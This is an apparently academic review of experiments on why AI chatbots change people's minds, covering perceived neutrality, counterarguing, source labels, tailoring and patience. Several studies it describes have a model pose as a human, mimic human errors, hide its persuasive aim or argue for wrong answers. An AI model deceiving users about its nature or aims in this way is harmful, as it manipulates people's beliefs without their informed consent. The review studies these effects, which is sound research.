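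The general warning made almost no difference. People apparently didn't need to believe that ChatGPT was unbiased, as long as they didn't think it was biased against them. The material about Altman added little to the warning about training data, which suggests that distrust of the company matters less than suspicion that the answers are slanted. Most participants who saw no warning had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics, so the reputation that helps it now could change if parties keep fighting over AI.

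Even so, most of the effect remained despite an explicit accusation of partisan bias. Perceived neutrality therefore seems to help an AI persuade, but it doesn't seem to be the main reason an AI can. The experiment had no human persuaders, so it can't show how much of AI's persuasive advantage over people comes from neutrality. A human whom participants suspected of favouring the other party might have lost just as much persuasive power.

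DiGiuseppe and Robison also examined what participants wrote. They found little sign that the warning made people ignore ChatGPT, either by writing less or by dismissing its evidence. Those who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued back more. Part of the benefit of seeming neutral may be that people argue back less.

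## The view that less is at stake socially, so people argue back less

People might argue less with a machine even if they don't think it is fair. An argument with another person is partly a contest, and most people would rather not lose. A machine could change that contest in two ways, which are easy to confuse because both would reduce counterarguing.

People may concede more readily to a machine because they lose nothing socially by doing so. Someone who admits a mistake to another person may lose standing in that person's eyes and give a rival a small victory. Ballot and colleagues hypothesized for this reason that people argue back less with a machine, and Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, mentions the related idea that an AI seems less judgmental than a person.

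The other possibility is that people gain nothing by arguing with a machine. People like changing someone's mind, so they may not bother to object to a chatbot if it has no mind to change.

A rough formula helps to keep the two ideas apart:

reason to argue back = (chance of changing the partner's mind × value of changing it) + face saved by not giving way − effort

People may argue back less with a machine because holding out saves them less face, or because their arguments are less likely to change its position. Researchers can try to alter one of these factors while keeping the other constant.

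### One AI under two labels

Tomaino (2026) describes the most directly relevant experiments in *From People to Prompts*. Geoff Tomaino, a marketing professor at the University of Florida, published them with Jung in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some of them that their partner was an AI chatbot and others that it was another participant, but a language model wrote the replies in both groups. It was instructed to move each participant towards the opposite of their initial position.

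Participants who thought they were talking to an AI openly disagreed less often. They used fewer negations and words such as "but" and "however", and they gave fewer reasons for their own position. They also moved further towards the other side.

This is a source effect, since the same AI argued under both labels. It can add to an AI's advantage only where people know or suspect that they are talking to a machine. Tomaino reports the direction of the differences but not their size, so we can't compare them with, for example, AI's lead over the champion debaters. Boissin and colleagues, however, found no significant difference when they presented a debunking AI as a human expert.

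The design depends on participants believing a false label. Many people can recognise an AI in conversation, as the debates with GPT-4 showed, so some participants who expected a human may have had doubts. If they behaved as they would with a machine, the experiments underestimate the label's effect. But anyone who suspected the researchers of lying might have become more argumentative, which would make the effect look larger than it is.

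Few people have much pride invested in what time they exercise, so conceding the point, even to a human stranger, is not very embarrassing. This choice of subject also makes the experiments a weak test of whether losing face matters in an argument about religion or abortion.

### How arguing back protects an opinion

Tomaino and Jung think participants who argue back less are more open to persuasion because arguing would have strengthened their original opinion. In Tomaino's example, someone says that morning workouts give them energy for the day. Their conversation partner answers that evening exercise can relieve stress, improve sleep and fit more easily around work. If the first person replies that it is easier to get motivated in the morning, they now have two reasons for their view instead of one, and they look for a third when the partner objects again.

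In this search, the person looks only for reasons to keep their opinion, and after several rounds they may have talked themselves into holding it more firmly. A participant who mostly listens hears the same case for evening exercise but doesn't build a case against it.

The debates run by Salvi and colleagues offer some independent support. In most conditions, people ended up more firmly on the side a computer had assigned them. Because they had not chosen that side, making arguments for it is a more likely cause than any existing conviction.

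The word counts alone don't show that less arguing caused more persuasion. People who find a partner convincing have less to object to, so arguing less could be a result of being persuaded. The counts also leave out any objections that participants kept to themselves. And people may argue less with an AI for a reason unrelated to labels, since the long, instant replies that Hackenburg and colleagues allowed their full-speed AI leave little room to object. Tomaino and Jung's comparison avoids this last problem because an AI wrote the replies in both groups. To address the other two, they needed to change how much people argued.

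### Three changes that reduced the AI's advantage

In one variation, the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded. Participants argued with it more, and the advantage of the AI label shrank. This is the best evidence that people hold back because arguing seems pointless. People who concede to a persuadable AI still don't risk being judged by it, so if that were why they update more readily, the advantage should not have shrunk. Another possible explanation is that a persuadable AI seems more like a person, which makes people dislike losing to it.

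In another variation, the researchers explicitly asked participants to persuade their partner. Participants again argued more with the AI, and its advantage shrank. Having this goal raises the value of changing the partner's mind, but in the formula a higher value makes no difference if the chance of success is zero. So either participants thought the AI was hard but not impossible to persuade, or they argued only because the researchers had asked them to.

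The goal is less useful for deciding between the two ideas about why people hold back, because failing at an assigned task can be embarrassing in itself. It is better evidence that arguing protects an opinion, because the AI's advantage fell when the researchers gave people a reason to argue without describing the AI.

The last variation replaced the conversation with a one-way message that participants couldn't answer. The AI label again lost its advantage over the human label. This fits both ideas, since participants had nobody to concede to or convince. It fits less well with the view that people trust machines to be neutral, because a neutral source should be just as trustworthy in a message as in a chat. Lu and colleagues did find people more receptive to one-way messages with an AI label, but they mostly measured willingness to engage, not changes of opinion.

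The table compares what each idea predicts for the AI label's advantage with what happened.

| Change to the experiment | If conceding is free | If arguing is pointless | If machines seem neutral | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants hear that the AI can be persuaded | Stays | Shrinks | Stays | Shrank |
| Participants have the goal of persuading their partner | Probably stays | Shrinks | Probably stays | Shrank |
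| Participants read a message they can't answer | Shrinks | Shrinks | Stays | Disappeared |

Only the idea that arguing is pointless correctly predicts all three results. But Tomaino reports that the advantage shrank in the first two variations without disappearing, so the other ideas could still explain part of the remainder.

### Why people think a machine won't budge

In pilot studies, participants rated AI as less persuadable than people. Asked why, many said that an AI can't genuinely hold an opinion, while others thought that its position was fixed or hard-coded. Both beliefs give people the same reason not to argue with it. *Artificial Intelligence and Persuasion*, which covers several studies with 1,668 participants, likewise starts from the idea that artificial agents lack goals and intentions. According to the paper, people therefore focus on how such an agent does things rather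 than why.

Tomaino and Jung propose that people argue with humans partly because changing someone's mind is satisfying. In four exploratory experiments with 1,176 participants, *Intuitive theories of persuasion shape engagement in discussion of polarizing topics* found that people who said information can change others' beliefs were more likely to debate important social issues. This is a correlation, and people who enjoy debating may come to believe that it works. But it suggests that expecting to succeed matters in arguments between humans too.

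People also seem to avoid pleading with machines when they have something practical to gain. *Negotiating Dissatisfactory Outcomes* (Huang, Suri and Sénécal, 2025) reports three experiments on consumers who had received an unfavourable decision. If an AI had made the decision, consumers were more likely to turn to a human to get it changed, because they expected a human to be more open to persuasion. The effect weakened when they saw information about similar outcomes from AI and humans, which made humans seem less open to persuasion. Much as in Tomaino and Jung's first variation, people behaved differently when the researchers changed their beliefs about who could be persuaded.

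However, the consumers took their case to a person instead of accepting the AI's decision, so believing that arguing won't change a machine's decision doesn't by itself make people agree with it. Participants in a persuasion experiment have no human to turn to and must keep replying to the chatbot, whereas someone at home can close the window or ask a friend.

The belief that AI can't be persuaded is only partly true. *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument*, from University of Arizona News, reports that the seven models tested gave way when users pressed mistaken claims. MIT Sloan reports nearly the opposite in a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants, who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. The more they challenged GPT-4's answers, the harder it defended them, which the researchers called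 "persuasion bombing".

These results needn't conflict, since models, tasks and instructions differ. An AI told to persuade has a reason to hold its position. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI persuaders gave up or changed their minds in 4.0% of categorised conversations, and human persuaders did so in 6.4%. The categorisation was only moderately reliable, so the gap may not mean much. If the categorisation is roughly right, participants who expect a persuader not to yield would usually be correct, whether the persuader is an AI or a human.

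Arguing with an AI may serve a purpose for the person arguing even when it won't change the AI's output. If Tomaino and Jung are right about the mechanism, raising objections helps people keep their own view whether or not the other side concedes. That is an advantage only when the view is true, since objecting also helps people hold on to mistakes.

### When a machine seems to take sides

People sometimes argue back even when they think a machine can't be persuaded. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, Americans who had read that ChatGPT favoured the party they opposed argued back more and changed their minds less. Learning that a chatbot's training made it partisan gives people, if anything, more reason to think its position is hard-coded. If people argue less when it seems pointless, these participants should have argued less.

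The journal version of that study, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, gives details that make the chatbot's style a less likely explanation for the result. ChatGPT had the same instructions for every participant, which were to choose whatever arguments and tone would persuade best and to keep its replies short. Each participant wrote three replies, so those who had seen no warning could also object.

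A likely explanation is that people argue for different reasons. Someone discussing exercise may argue mainly for the pleasure of persuading the other person, and lose interest when that seems impossible. Someone facing what looks like propaganda from a rival party may want to defend their side even if they can't convince anyone. Tomaino and Jung's explanation should therefore work better for everyday opinions than for ones tied to a person's politics.

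### Losing face to a computer

The idea that conceding to a machine has no social consequences draws on older research into what people will tell a computer. In *It's only a computer* (Lucas, Gratch and colleagues, 2014), people answered health-screening questions from an animated interviewer. Some believed the interviewer was automated, and others believed a person controlled it. Those who thought it was automated reported less fear of disclosing things about themselves and less concern with making a good impression. Observers also rated them as more willing to disclose.

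Fear of judgment evidently affects how people talk, and a machine can reduce it. But people who admit to low moods or heavy drinking may still not admit that an opponent is right. Their candour might instead help an AI persuade them by giving it better information. A debunking dialogue starts with the participant's own reasons for a belief, and someone embarrassed by their real reason may give a human a more respectable one. If they tell the AI the real reason, it can address that reason, and would then persuade them better even if they argued just as much.

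People may also expect less judgment from a machine in political arguments. That would fit Lira Luttges and colleagues' finding that people prefer an AI opponent to a human one, though they may prefer the AI simply because they dislike the other party's supporters.

The main objection is that people often treat computers as social beings. Havin and Kleinman point to decades of research in which people responded socially to computers and sometimes applied social norms to them. In one of the best-known examples, *Are People Polite to Computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999), people evaluated a computer they had just worked with. Those who entered their evaluation on that computer rated it more kindly than those who used a different computer or paper. If people take care not to offend a machine, they may also mind losing an argument to one, particularly when it writes as fluently as a person.

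Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) note in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* that people respond socially to computers even when they know full well that the system is artificial. An AI label may therefore remove only part of the embarrassment.

Participants in these experiments also have little reason to feel embarrassed in front of their human partners, who are usually strangers at the other end of a text chat whom they will never meet. Conceding to such a stranger may be only slightly more embarrassing than conceding to a chatbot, and a researcher may later read the conversation in either case. Conceding to a colleague in a meeting, or to a brother-in-law at dinner, is much more embarrassing. If losing face matters, the benefit of talking to a machine should be largest when compared with talking to people one knows, but the label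 experiments don't include that comparison.

### Believers who did argue with the chatbot

Everyone in Costello and colleagues' 2024 study of conspiracy beliefs knew they were talking to an AI. If either idea is right, this should have reduced counterarguing. Brown and colleagues (2026) examined the study's public transcripts using statistical models and close reading. Wardle and colleagues summarise the results as showing that resistance was central to the conversations of the participants most invested in their theory.

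Some of these participants objected to the chatbot's character as well as its evidence. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Another thought it couldn't recognise nuance and believed whatever anybody told it. A third was less ready than the AI to trust official government sources. Wardle and colleagues call this negative anthropomorphism, which means attributing unflattering human qualities, such as naivety, to a machine and then using them as a reason to dismiss what it says.

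These remarks don't fit well with the idea that arguing with a machine involves no social contest. The participants treated the AI much as a worldly person treats a gullible one, and some clearly did not want to give way to it. The participants also differed from the people in Tomaino and Jung's pilot studies, who thought that an AI has no real opinions or only fixed ones.

The remarks fit better with the idea that people argue when they think they can succeed. A participant who considers the AI gullible may think it can be set right, since a gullible partner believes what others say. But "You believe anything" could equally be an excuse to end the discussion without listening, and we can't tell from a few quotations which was more common.

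Wardle and colleagues conclude more broadly that people bring different ideas of what an AI is to the same conversation. One reader may take a reply as expert knowledge, and another as a company script. Most experiments don't measure these ideas beforehand, and an average can hide the differences. For example, the label "AI" might make one participant listen and another argue harder, with little net effect across the group.

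The transcripts fit Costello and colleagues' finding that belief fell least among people who called their theory extremely important. Arguing back may make these people less likely to change their minds, as Tomaino and Jung's mechanism implies. Or they may both argue more and change their minds less because they care more about the theory and have already collected more reasons for it.

The resistance is also consistent with the claim that people argue *less* with machines, because people who care may still argue a great deal. The believers who lectured the chatbot about its innocence might have argued even harder with a person. The 2024 study can't test this, because no participant thought their partner was human.

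## The view that patience, courtesy and tailored replies make the difference

According to the fourth explanation, AI changes more minds because it keeps answering, stays civil and tailors each answer to what the person has just said. Someone whom a conspiracy believer calls naive may take offence or give up, while a chatbot keeps replying politely however often the believer repeats the remark. Gordon Pennycook, who co-wrote the 2024 study of conspiracy beliefs, stresses the tailoring. MIT Sloan quotes him as saying that evidence matters more than researchers had thought, "so long as it is actually related to people's beliefs".

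A persuader can have one of these qualities without the others. A doorstep campaigner, for example, may be persistent but irritating, or may listen well but have nothing relevant to say. Researchers have tested persistence, courtesy and tailoring more or less separately, with different results.

### Keeping the conversation going

In the policy experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues let participants leave a conversation after the second turn and ended every conversation at the tenth. (One turn is a message from the participant and the persuader's reply.) The full-speed AI kept people talking for longer than the coached debaters did, averaging 6.5 turns per conversation compared with 4.7.

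But the AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when researchers slowed it to a debater's pace, even though it kept people talking for 6.4 turns. Multiplying turns by message length gives a rough total of 350 words per conversation for the slowed AI, 280 for the debaters and 1,900 for the full-speed AI. Persistence wasn't enough to beat the debaters without the full-speed AI's volume of text.

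Patience may still have helped. The slowed AI took nearly two more turns to match the debaters, and it might have fallen short if every conversation had stopped after five turns. The number of turns wasn't randomized, so we can't tell how much the extra ones helped.

A machine also doesn't get tired, but this seems to have made little difference. Human persuaders often held several conversations back to back, and the canvassers averaged about 51 each on policy alone. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the humans were no less effective in their later conversations than in their earlier ones. Practice could have hidden some fatigue, since persuaders may have become more skilled as they tired.

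These persuaders were paid to talk to strangers for about 15 minutes. A relative who has heard the same theory many times may have far less patience, and the experiments don't compare AI with people in that position.

### Listening well

According to a psychological theory described in *Attitudes in an interpersonal context*, courtesy should help because people who talk to an attentive listener feel safe enough to speak honestly. This can make them less anxious and defensive, and more willing to reconsider.

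People do seem to like talking to AI systems. In the donation experiment, participants rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the professional canvassers, though these ratings may reflect the same general goodwill as their other ratings.

*Listen for a change?* (Santoro, Broockman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether good listening makes a persuader more effective. Professional canvassers spoke with 1,485 Americans about unauthorised immigration in video calls of about ten minutes. For each call, the researchers randomly decided whether the canvasser would tell a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and, separately, whether the canvasser would practise skilled, nonjudgmental listening.

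The story reduced prejudice and changed policy attitudes, and the changes lasted at least five weeks. Listening improved participants' opinion of the canvasser and made them think harder about the subject, but the story worked just as well without the listening. In *Does Listening Really Change Minds?* (2025), a release from the British Friends of the Hebrew University, Roni Porat concludes that listening has clear value between people but may do less to change minds than researchers had assumed.

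This experiment is good evidence that a sympathetic manner doesn't add much to a persuasive message, because the researchers varied the manner and the message independently. The persuaders were humans on video, though, and a canvasser who doesn't practise skilled listening can still be polite, so the experiment doesn't show that a persuader can be rude without becoming less persuasive.

### Making an AI warmer

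*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) tested the effects of making an AI assistant warm and of fitting its answers to the user's circumstances. Either change on its own made the assistant less persuasive. With both changes, it was 3.6 points less persuasive than the neutral version, but that difference could be due to chance. Neither change significantly affected trust.

The changes also altered the length and readability of the answers, so warmth itself may not have made the assistant less persuasive. But the experiment provides no evidence that a friendlier AI persuades better. It compared a warm assistant with a neutral one, and comparing a courteous assistant with an insulting one might give a different result.

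Other experiments tested a gentle manner with little or no argument. In *Just the facts*, an AI that had to persuade without counterevidence had no detectable effect. In the 2025 British policy experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found deep canvassing less effective than a plain instruction to persuade.

*Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* describes a chatbot that asked believers in conspiracy theories to reflect on the uncertainties in their theory. Those who talked to it were less convinced afterwards. Such questions are polite, but one like "How could you check that?" can also lead someone to notice that they have no answer.

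### A conversation against a single message

The ability to answer each objection should give a conversation an advantage over a fixed text. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tested this in two experiments with 1,862 and 1,819 Americans. One was about immigration and the other about political topics in schools. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing view in one of four ways:

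- It wrote one generic message.
- It wrote one message for that participant, using their background and political views.
- It argued with the participant for six turns.
- It conducted a six-turn "motivational interview", a technique from counselling in which questions help people find their own reasons to change.

Argyle and colleagues expected the four approaches to rank in that order, with the generic message weakest and the motivational interview strongest. Instead, the first three had similar effects. Most of the effects were between 2.5 and 4 percentage points, compared with people who had read or chatted about board games. The motivational interview was often the weakest, and on immigration it had no clear effect.

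The interview was designed to be patient and courteous, but GPT-4 also had instructions not to introduce new arguments. The result therefore shows that a patient, courteous manner does little to make up for missing content. The listening experiment is better evidence on whether manner adds anything when the content stays the same.

The result for the six-turn argument conflicts less than it seems to with the British experiments, where a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single message. A gain of that proportion on an effect of 2.5 to 4 points would be about 1 to 2 points, and Argyle and colleagues estimate that they could not reliably detect differences below about 1.5 points. Their experiments rule out a large benefit from six turns of argument, but not a benefit of the size the British researchers found.

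### A person's reasons and a person's profile

"Tailoring" can mean answering a person's stated reasons or choosing arguments to suit their profile. Suppose a 58-year-old woman who votes Conservative thinks a shooting was staged because the guards reacted slowly. An AI can explain why guards might react slowly, or it can choose arguments meant to appeal to Conservative women in their fifties.

Answering the reason a person gives helps if the answer is good, but tailoring an argument to their profile helps only if different groups respond differently to the same argument. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* notes that other researchers have disputed this assumption.

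The table shows how much further people moved towards the AI's position when the AI had personal information about them. Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| What the AI could use | Compared with | Extra change |
|---|---|---|
| The participant's own theory about the attempt to kill Donald Trump | A fixed list of facts | 5.6 pp (1.5 to 9.7) |
| The participant's own theory about the killing of Charlie Kirk | A fixed list of facts | 6.5 pp (3.4 to 9.5) |
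| The participant's values, as well as their claim about the 2020 election | The claim without the values | −1.3 pp (−3.9 to 1.2) |
| Personal information supplied before a chat about British policy | No information in advance | 0.4 pp (0.2 to 0.6) |

The first two results, from *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, are the best support for the idea that answering people's own reasons makes the difference. Participants who only read a list of facts were not told how those facts bore on their particular theory. But the conversations differed from the list in other ways, since the AI also advised caution while little was known, asked questions and expressed understanding for people's suspicions.

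Researchers could test how much tailoring matters by showing some participants replies that the AI had written for someone else with a different version of the same theory. If those replies were nearly as persuasive, tailoring would matter little.

The third result comes from the first of the two experiments in *Dialogues on Democracy*. Both versions of the AI received the participant's claim about election fraud and instructions to work from the participant's reasoning. One also received a summary of what the participant had written about their values, with instructions to use it without making this obvious.

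An AI given people's beliefs but not their values reduced belief that fraud had decided the election by 3.7 points more than an AI that only contradicted the claim without giving reasons. For an AI given both, the difference was 2.4 points, which was not statistically significant after adjustment for multiple comparisons (p = 0.10). The two versions didn't differ significantly, so adding people's values had no detectable benefit, although the confidence interval allows for a gain of about a point.

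The last row comes from the British experiments, which tested personalisation. In one method, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the model the participant's initial rating and a written explanation of it. Other methods also supplied details such as age, gender and party. No method added more than a point. But a model without this information could still read what the participant typed during the chat and answer those reasons from the second or third message onwards. The experiment therefore measured the benefit of having the information before the chat, and the small gains don't show that responding to what a person says has little effect.

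Tailoring messages to people's profiles has less support. Argyle and colleagues' personalised message, which drew on answers about age, religion, occupation, party and much else, did about as well as their generic one. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) report in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* that fitting a language model's political messages to people's demographics made them no more persuasive, though they expect that better models or other methods may still show a benefit. GPT-4 did well in live debates when it had personal data, but after the correction its results no longer differed clearly from those of GPT-4 without the data, so they don't show that the data helped.

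There is reasonable evidence that answering what a person has said helps persuade them, but present evidence suggests that adjusting the argument to the kind of person they are has a small effect at most. Tailoring is still compatible with the evidence account, because an AI can answer the woman's point about the guards only if it has something relevant to say about guards. A well-read human could give the same answer. *Just the facts* combines the two ideas when it credits the AI's success to factual counterarguments that address people's specific reasons.

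The throughput experiment also fits this combination. A 55-word reply has room to answer one objection properly, while a reply of nearly 300 words can answer several. Making the AI's replies slower and shorter may therefore have reduced how much of each person's case it could address, as well as how many facts it could supply.

### Patience over weeks or months

Almost all these results come from conversations that lasted minutes, which is too short to test patience properly, because a calm human can stay patient for a quarter of an hour. If a machine's patience gives it an advantage, that advantage should appear when the same person raises the same objections for the tenth week running, because by then many human persuaders would have lost their temper or given up.

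Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' policy experiments could return for several sessions, but each session within an experiment covered a different issue. The researchers leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect. Argyle and colleagues likewise say that the effects of longer and repeated exposure are unknown.

To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to discuss one subject every week for several months, either with an AI or with the same human each time. The human might tire, but might also become a friend whose opinion matters to the participant. The AI would not necessarily benefit from repetition either. In the quiz where Claude competed with paid human persuaders, its lead shrank from question to question, apparently because people grew warier after catching it arguing for wrong answers.

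Someone whom a patient AI has talked out of one rumour may also need just as much help with the next. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025) reports that talking with a chatbot helped people give up false beliefs but did not lastingly improve their ability to judge claims without it.

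## Whether believing the partner is a machine changes the result

Tomaino and Jung's experiments are the best evidence that the same words persuade people more when labeled as an AI's. Three other teams also had an AI argue under different labels in live conversation, and none detected an advantage for the AI label. In one of the three, people changed their minds much more when they thought the AI was a human.

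Labeling the partner as an AI should make it more persuasive if people trust machines to be neutral or argue with them less. Evidence and courteous, relevant answers should persuade people whatever the label. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI was more persuasive than humans without an announced label, but a label might have increased or reduced its advantage.

### An AI presented as an expert

Boissin and colleagues had GPT-4o argue for two rounds with 955 people, of whom 506 had named a conspiracy theory they believed and 449 had named some other belief that experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was an "expert". Separately, they varied whether the model wrote in its usual style or imitated a person.

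Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs. Neither the label nor the style made a detectable difference. The researchers also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two statistical models account for the data, and it favoured a model without label and style by about 518,000 to 1. This is less decisive than it looks because the other model also included every combination of label, style and type of belief, and the calculation penalises a model for terms that explain nothing.

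The same regression estimated the difference between the two types of belief to within about 2.4 points either way. The label also split the sample roughly in half, so the regression should estimate its effect about as precisely. Since the label's p-value was above 0.25, the label is unlikely to have had an effect of more than about 4 points in either direction.

In their closing comments, 45% of the expert group clearly described a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. The doubters would have diluted the label's effect if it works only on people who believe it, but the result was the same when the researchers excluded participants who had detected the AI. More people also dropped out of the expert group than the AI group (47.5% against 42.7%), and the result held when the researchers assumed that nobody who left had changed their mind.

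Perhaps the AI label made no difference because it didn't make participants counterargue less. Boissin and colleagues found that participants used a slightly narrower vocabulary with an AI but, unlike Tomaino and Jung, found no significant difference in the use of words that connect arguments.

### An expert, another respondent or ChatGPT

A neutral machine should have a larger persuasive advantage over an ordinary person than over an expert. *Artificial Influence?*, the paper on Goel's experiment, reports both comparisons. The 1,690 American participants each held at least one false or unsupported belief, for example that widespread fraud had affected the 2020 election. All of them talked with ChatGPT for up to five rounds, but the researchers told each participant that the partner was ChatGPT, an expert on the topic, or another survey respondent who disagreed with them.

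Participants became less certain of their belief under every label, and 29% switched to the accurate alternative. The expert label reduced certainty significantly more than the fellow-respondent label did, but the ChatGPT label did not. These comparisons don't prove that the expert label reduced certainty more than the ChatGPT label, because the ChatGPT label's effect could lie between the other two without differing significantly from either.

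The comparison with a fellow respondent counts against the neutrality explanation. Participants knew that this person disagreed with them, so they had good reason to expect a partner who would defend the other side, yet the ChatGPT label brought no detectable advantage. The researchers also did not find that the label worked better on people who considered AI objective or knowledgeable. If trust in a machine's neutrality explained the persuasion, those people should have changed their views most.

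### Labels on policy arguments

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. An AI had written all the messages, and the researchers had corrected the factual errors. They labeled each message as coming from an expert AI model or a human policy expert, or left it unlabeled.

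Support for the policies rose by 9.7 percentage points on average. The rise was 1.0 point smaller under the AI label than under the human label (confidence interval from 2.9 points smaller to 0.8 points larger), and it differed by 0.1 points between the AI label and no label. Among older participants, however, the rise was 3.1 points smaller under the AI label than under the human label (interval 0.5 to 5.8).

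The researchers chose policies that people rarely discuss and that don't divide the parties. This made persuasion easier, but it also gave participants little reason to suspect a human expert of bias. A machine's supposed neutrality would matter more on abortion or immigration, so the experiment is a weak test of whether seeming neutral makes machines more persuasive.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested an AI label in live conversations with 1,500 British adults about 60 policy issues. A campaign's chatbot raised support by 12.6 points when the researchers disclosed nothing and by 13.1 points when a card and a permanent banner identified it as AI. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 0.1 points (90% confidence interval −2.0 to 2.1).

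However, 98% to 99% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI, and nearly 30% of those who had seen no label remembered one. The experiment therefore shows that labeling a chatbot as an AI changes little when people already know it is one, but it didn't test what would have happened if they had believed it was a person.

A third group saw the same AI label together with the chatbot's instructions, which named the position it would argue for and told it to hide its aim. Support in this group rose by only 6.3 points, and participants reported more counterarguing. They evidently responded to learning the chatbot's aim, while the AI label alone had almost no effect.

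### When the human label worked better

Ballot and colleagues expected the AI label to help because they thought people would argue less with a machine, worry less about losing face, and consider it more neutral. They also chose a subject where those advantages should matter, since their participants had negative attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines and believed a conspiracy theory about the pandemic.

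Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, argued against the theory for three rounds. The researchers told one group that the partner was an AI and told another that the partner was a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training. A second copy of the model rewrote the messages for both groups to sound human, so that the style wouldn't differ. A control group chatted about the fire department.

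| Group | Participants | Change in confidence | Ended below the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI label | 185 | −7.1 pp | 12% |
| Human label | 182 | −12.9 pp | 18% |
| Control conversation | 187 | +0.8 pp | under 1% |

The human label was more effective than the AI label by 5.9 percentage points (confidence interval 2.6 to 9.2). It made little difference which of the three human roles participants had heard about. The difference in how many people ended below the midpoint was not statistically significant.

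Participants' answers about the conversation also contradicted the predictions. Participants whose partner was labelled an AI rated that partner as less neutral and more threatening to their freedom and self-image. They didn't report significantly less counterarguing, and the estimate was in the direction of more.

A mediation analysis linked 3.9 points of the human label's advantage to perceived neutrality. Taken at face value, this means that seeming neutral helps a persuader, but that partners labeled human seemed more neutral than those labeled as machines. The researchers asked about neutrality after the conversation, though, so people who remained unconvinced may have rated their partner as less neutral for that reason.

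The roles may have made the supposed humans look harmless. They came with backstories, such as training journalists to discuss complicated topics, and a trainee has no obvious stake in the pandemic. The AI label may also have clashed with the writing. Ballot and colleagues had instructed the model to skip all praise and sympathy, go straight to its counterarguments and make small grammatical mistakes. Such messages would seem normal from a hurried journalist but may have seemed curt and careless from a chatbot. Boissin and colleagues' similar instructions didn't make either label more or less effective, which counts somewhat against this possibility.

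### The results side by side

The table compares these experiments with the two sets of studies that found an advantage for the AI label. Negative numbers mean the AI label was less persuasive than the alternative.

| Study | Subject | AI label compared with | Could participants reply? | Result for the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomaino and Jung | Everyday opinions, such as when to exercise | Another participant | Yes | More persuasive |
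| Lu and colleagues | Healthcare, vaccination, gun control | Another participant, expert, influencer or advocacy group | No | People more receptive; only preliminary evidence of attitude change |
| Boissin and colleagues | Conspiracy theories and other unsupported beliefs | "Expert" | Yes | No detectable difference |
| *Artificial Influence?* | False or unsupported beliefs | Another respondent | Yes | No significant advantage |
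| *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* | Four little-discussed policies | Policy expert | No | −1.0 pp (−2.9 to 0.8) |
| *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* | 60 policy issues | No label | Yes | 0.1 pp (90% interval −2.0 to 2.1) |
| Ballot and colleagues | COVID-19 conspiracy theories | Student, journalist or trainee social worker | Yes | −5.9 pp (−9.2 to −2.6) |

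These results don't support the claim that people generally update more because they think their partner is a machine. They fit the evidence account better, since an AI changed people's minds under every label. But that account predicts that the label has no effect, and the results from Tomaino and Jung and from Ballot and colleagues depart from that prediction in opposite directions.

### Why the results might differ

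The label's effect may depend on the subject. Tomaino and Jung's participants discussed matters of taste, while the conversations in which the AI label had no advantage over a human one were about matters of fact. On a question of fact, people may want to know who is better informed, and so give some weight to an expert's standing. Nobody is an authority on whether you should prefer to exercise in the morning, so there the label may mainly affect how much people argue. This explanation fits the pattern but is a guess, because none of these teams randomly assigned people to discuss taste or fact under both labels. Boissin also told Dolan that political attitudes, and beliefs with no clear true or false answer, still needed testing.

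There is better evidence that the choice of human for comparison matters. In *Artificial Influence?*, the same chatbot was more persuasive when presented as an expert than as another respondent, so a study that compares AI only with experts will make the AI label look less persuasive. But the choice of human can't explain all the differences between results. Goel's experiment and Tomaino and Jung's both used an ordinary participant as the human, and only one of them found an advantage for AI. Ballot and colleagues found a large human advantage even though the humans in their comparison were a student and two other people who were not medical experts.

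In Tomaino and Jung's experiments, the AI label's advantage disappeared when participants couldn't reply. That may be why labels on policy messages had so little effect. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* likewise reports that a misleading article influenced readers whether the researchers attributed it to a human or an AI. But being able to reply isn't enough to produce the advantage, because participants could also reply in three of the experiments where it didn't appear.

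Lu and colleagues did find an advantage with one-way messages, but mostly in how receptive people felt. Such ratings conflict across studies. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people trusted comments more and rated them higher under a human label than under an AI label. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive under an AI label. In another experiment it describes, learning that an AI had written some advice made the source seem less competent but didn't change people's intention to use the advice. People's opinion of an author can evidently change without changing the effect of the words, so I would give ratings little weight when a study has also measured beliefs.

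### Participants who saw through the label

Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who were told their partner was human but doubted it, about a third of those who would otherwise have counted in that group. The AI group was told the truth about its partner, so the exclusions removed people from only one side of a randomised comparison. Those people may have been more sceptical of everything they read.

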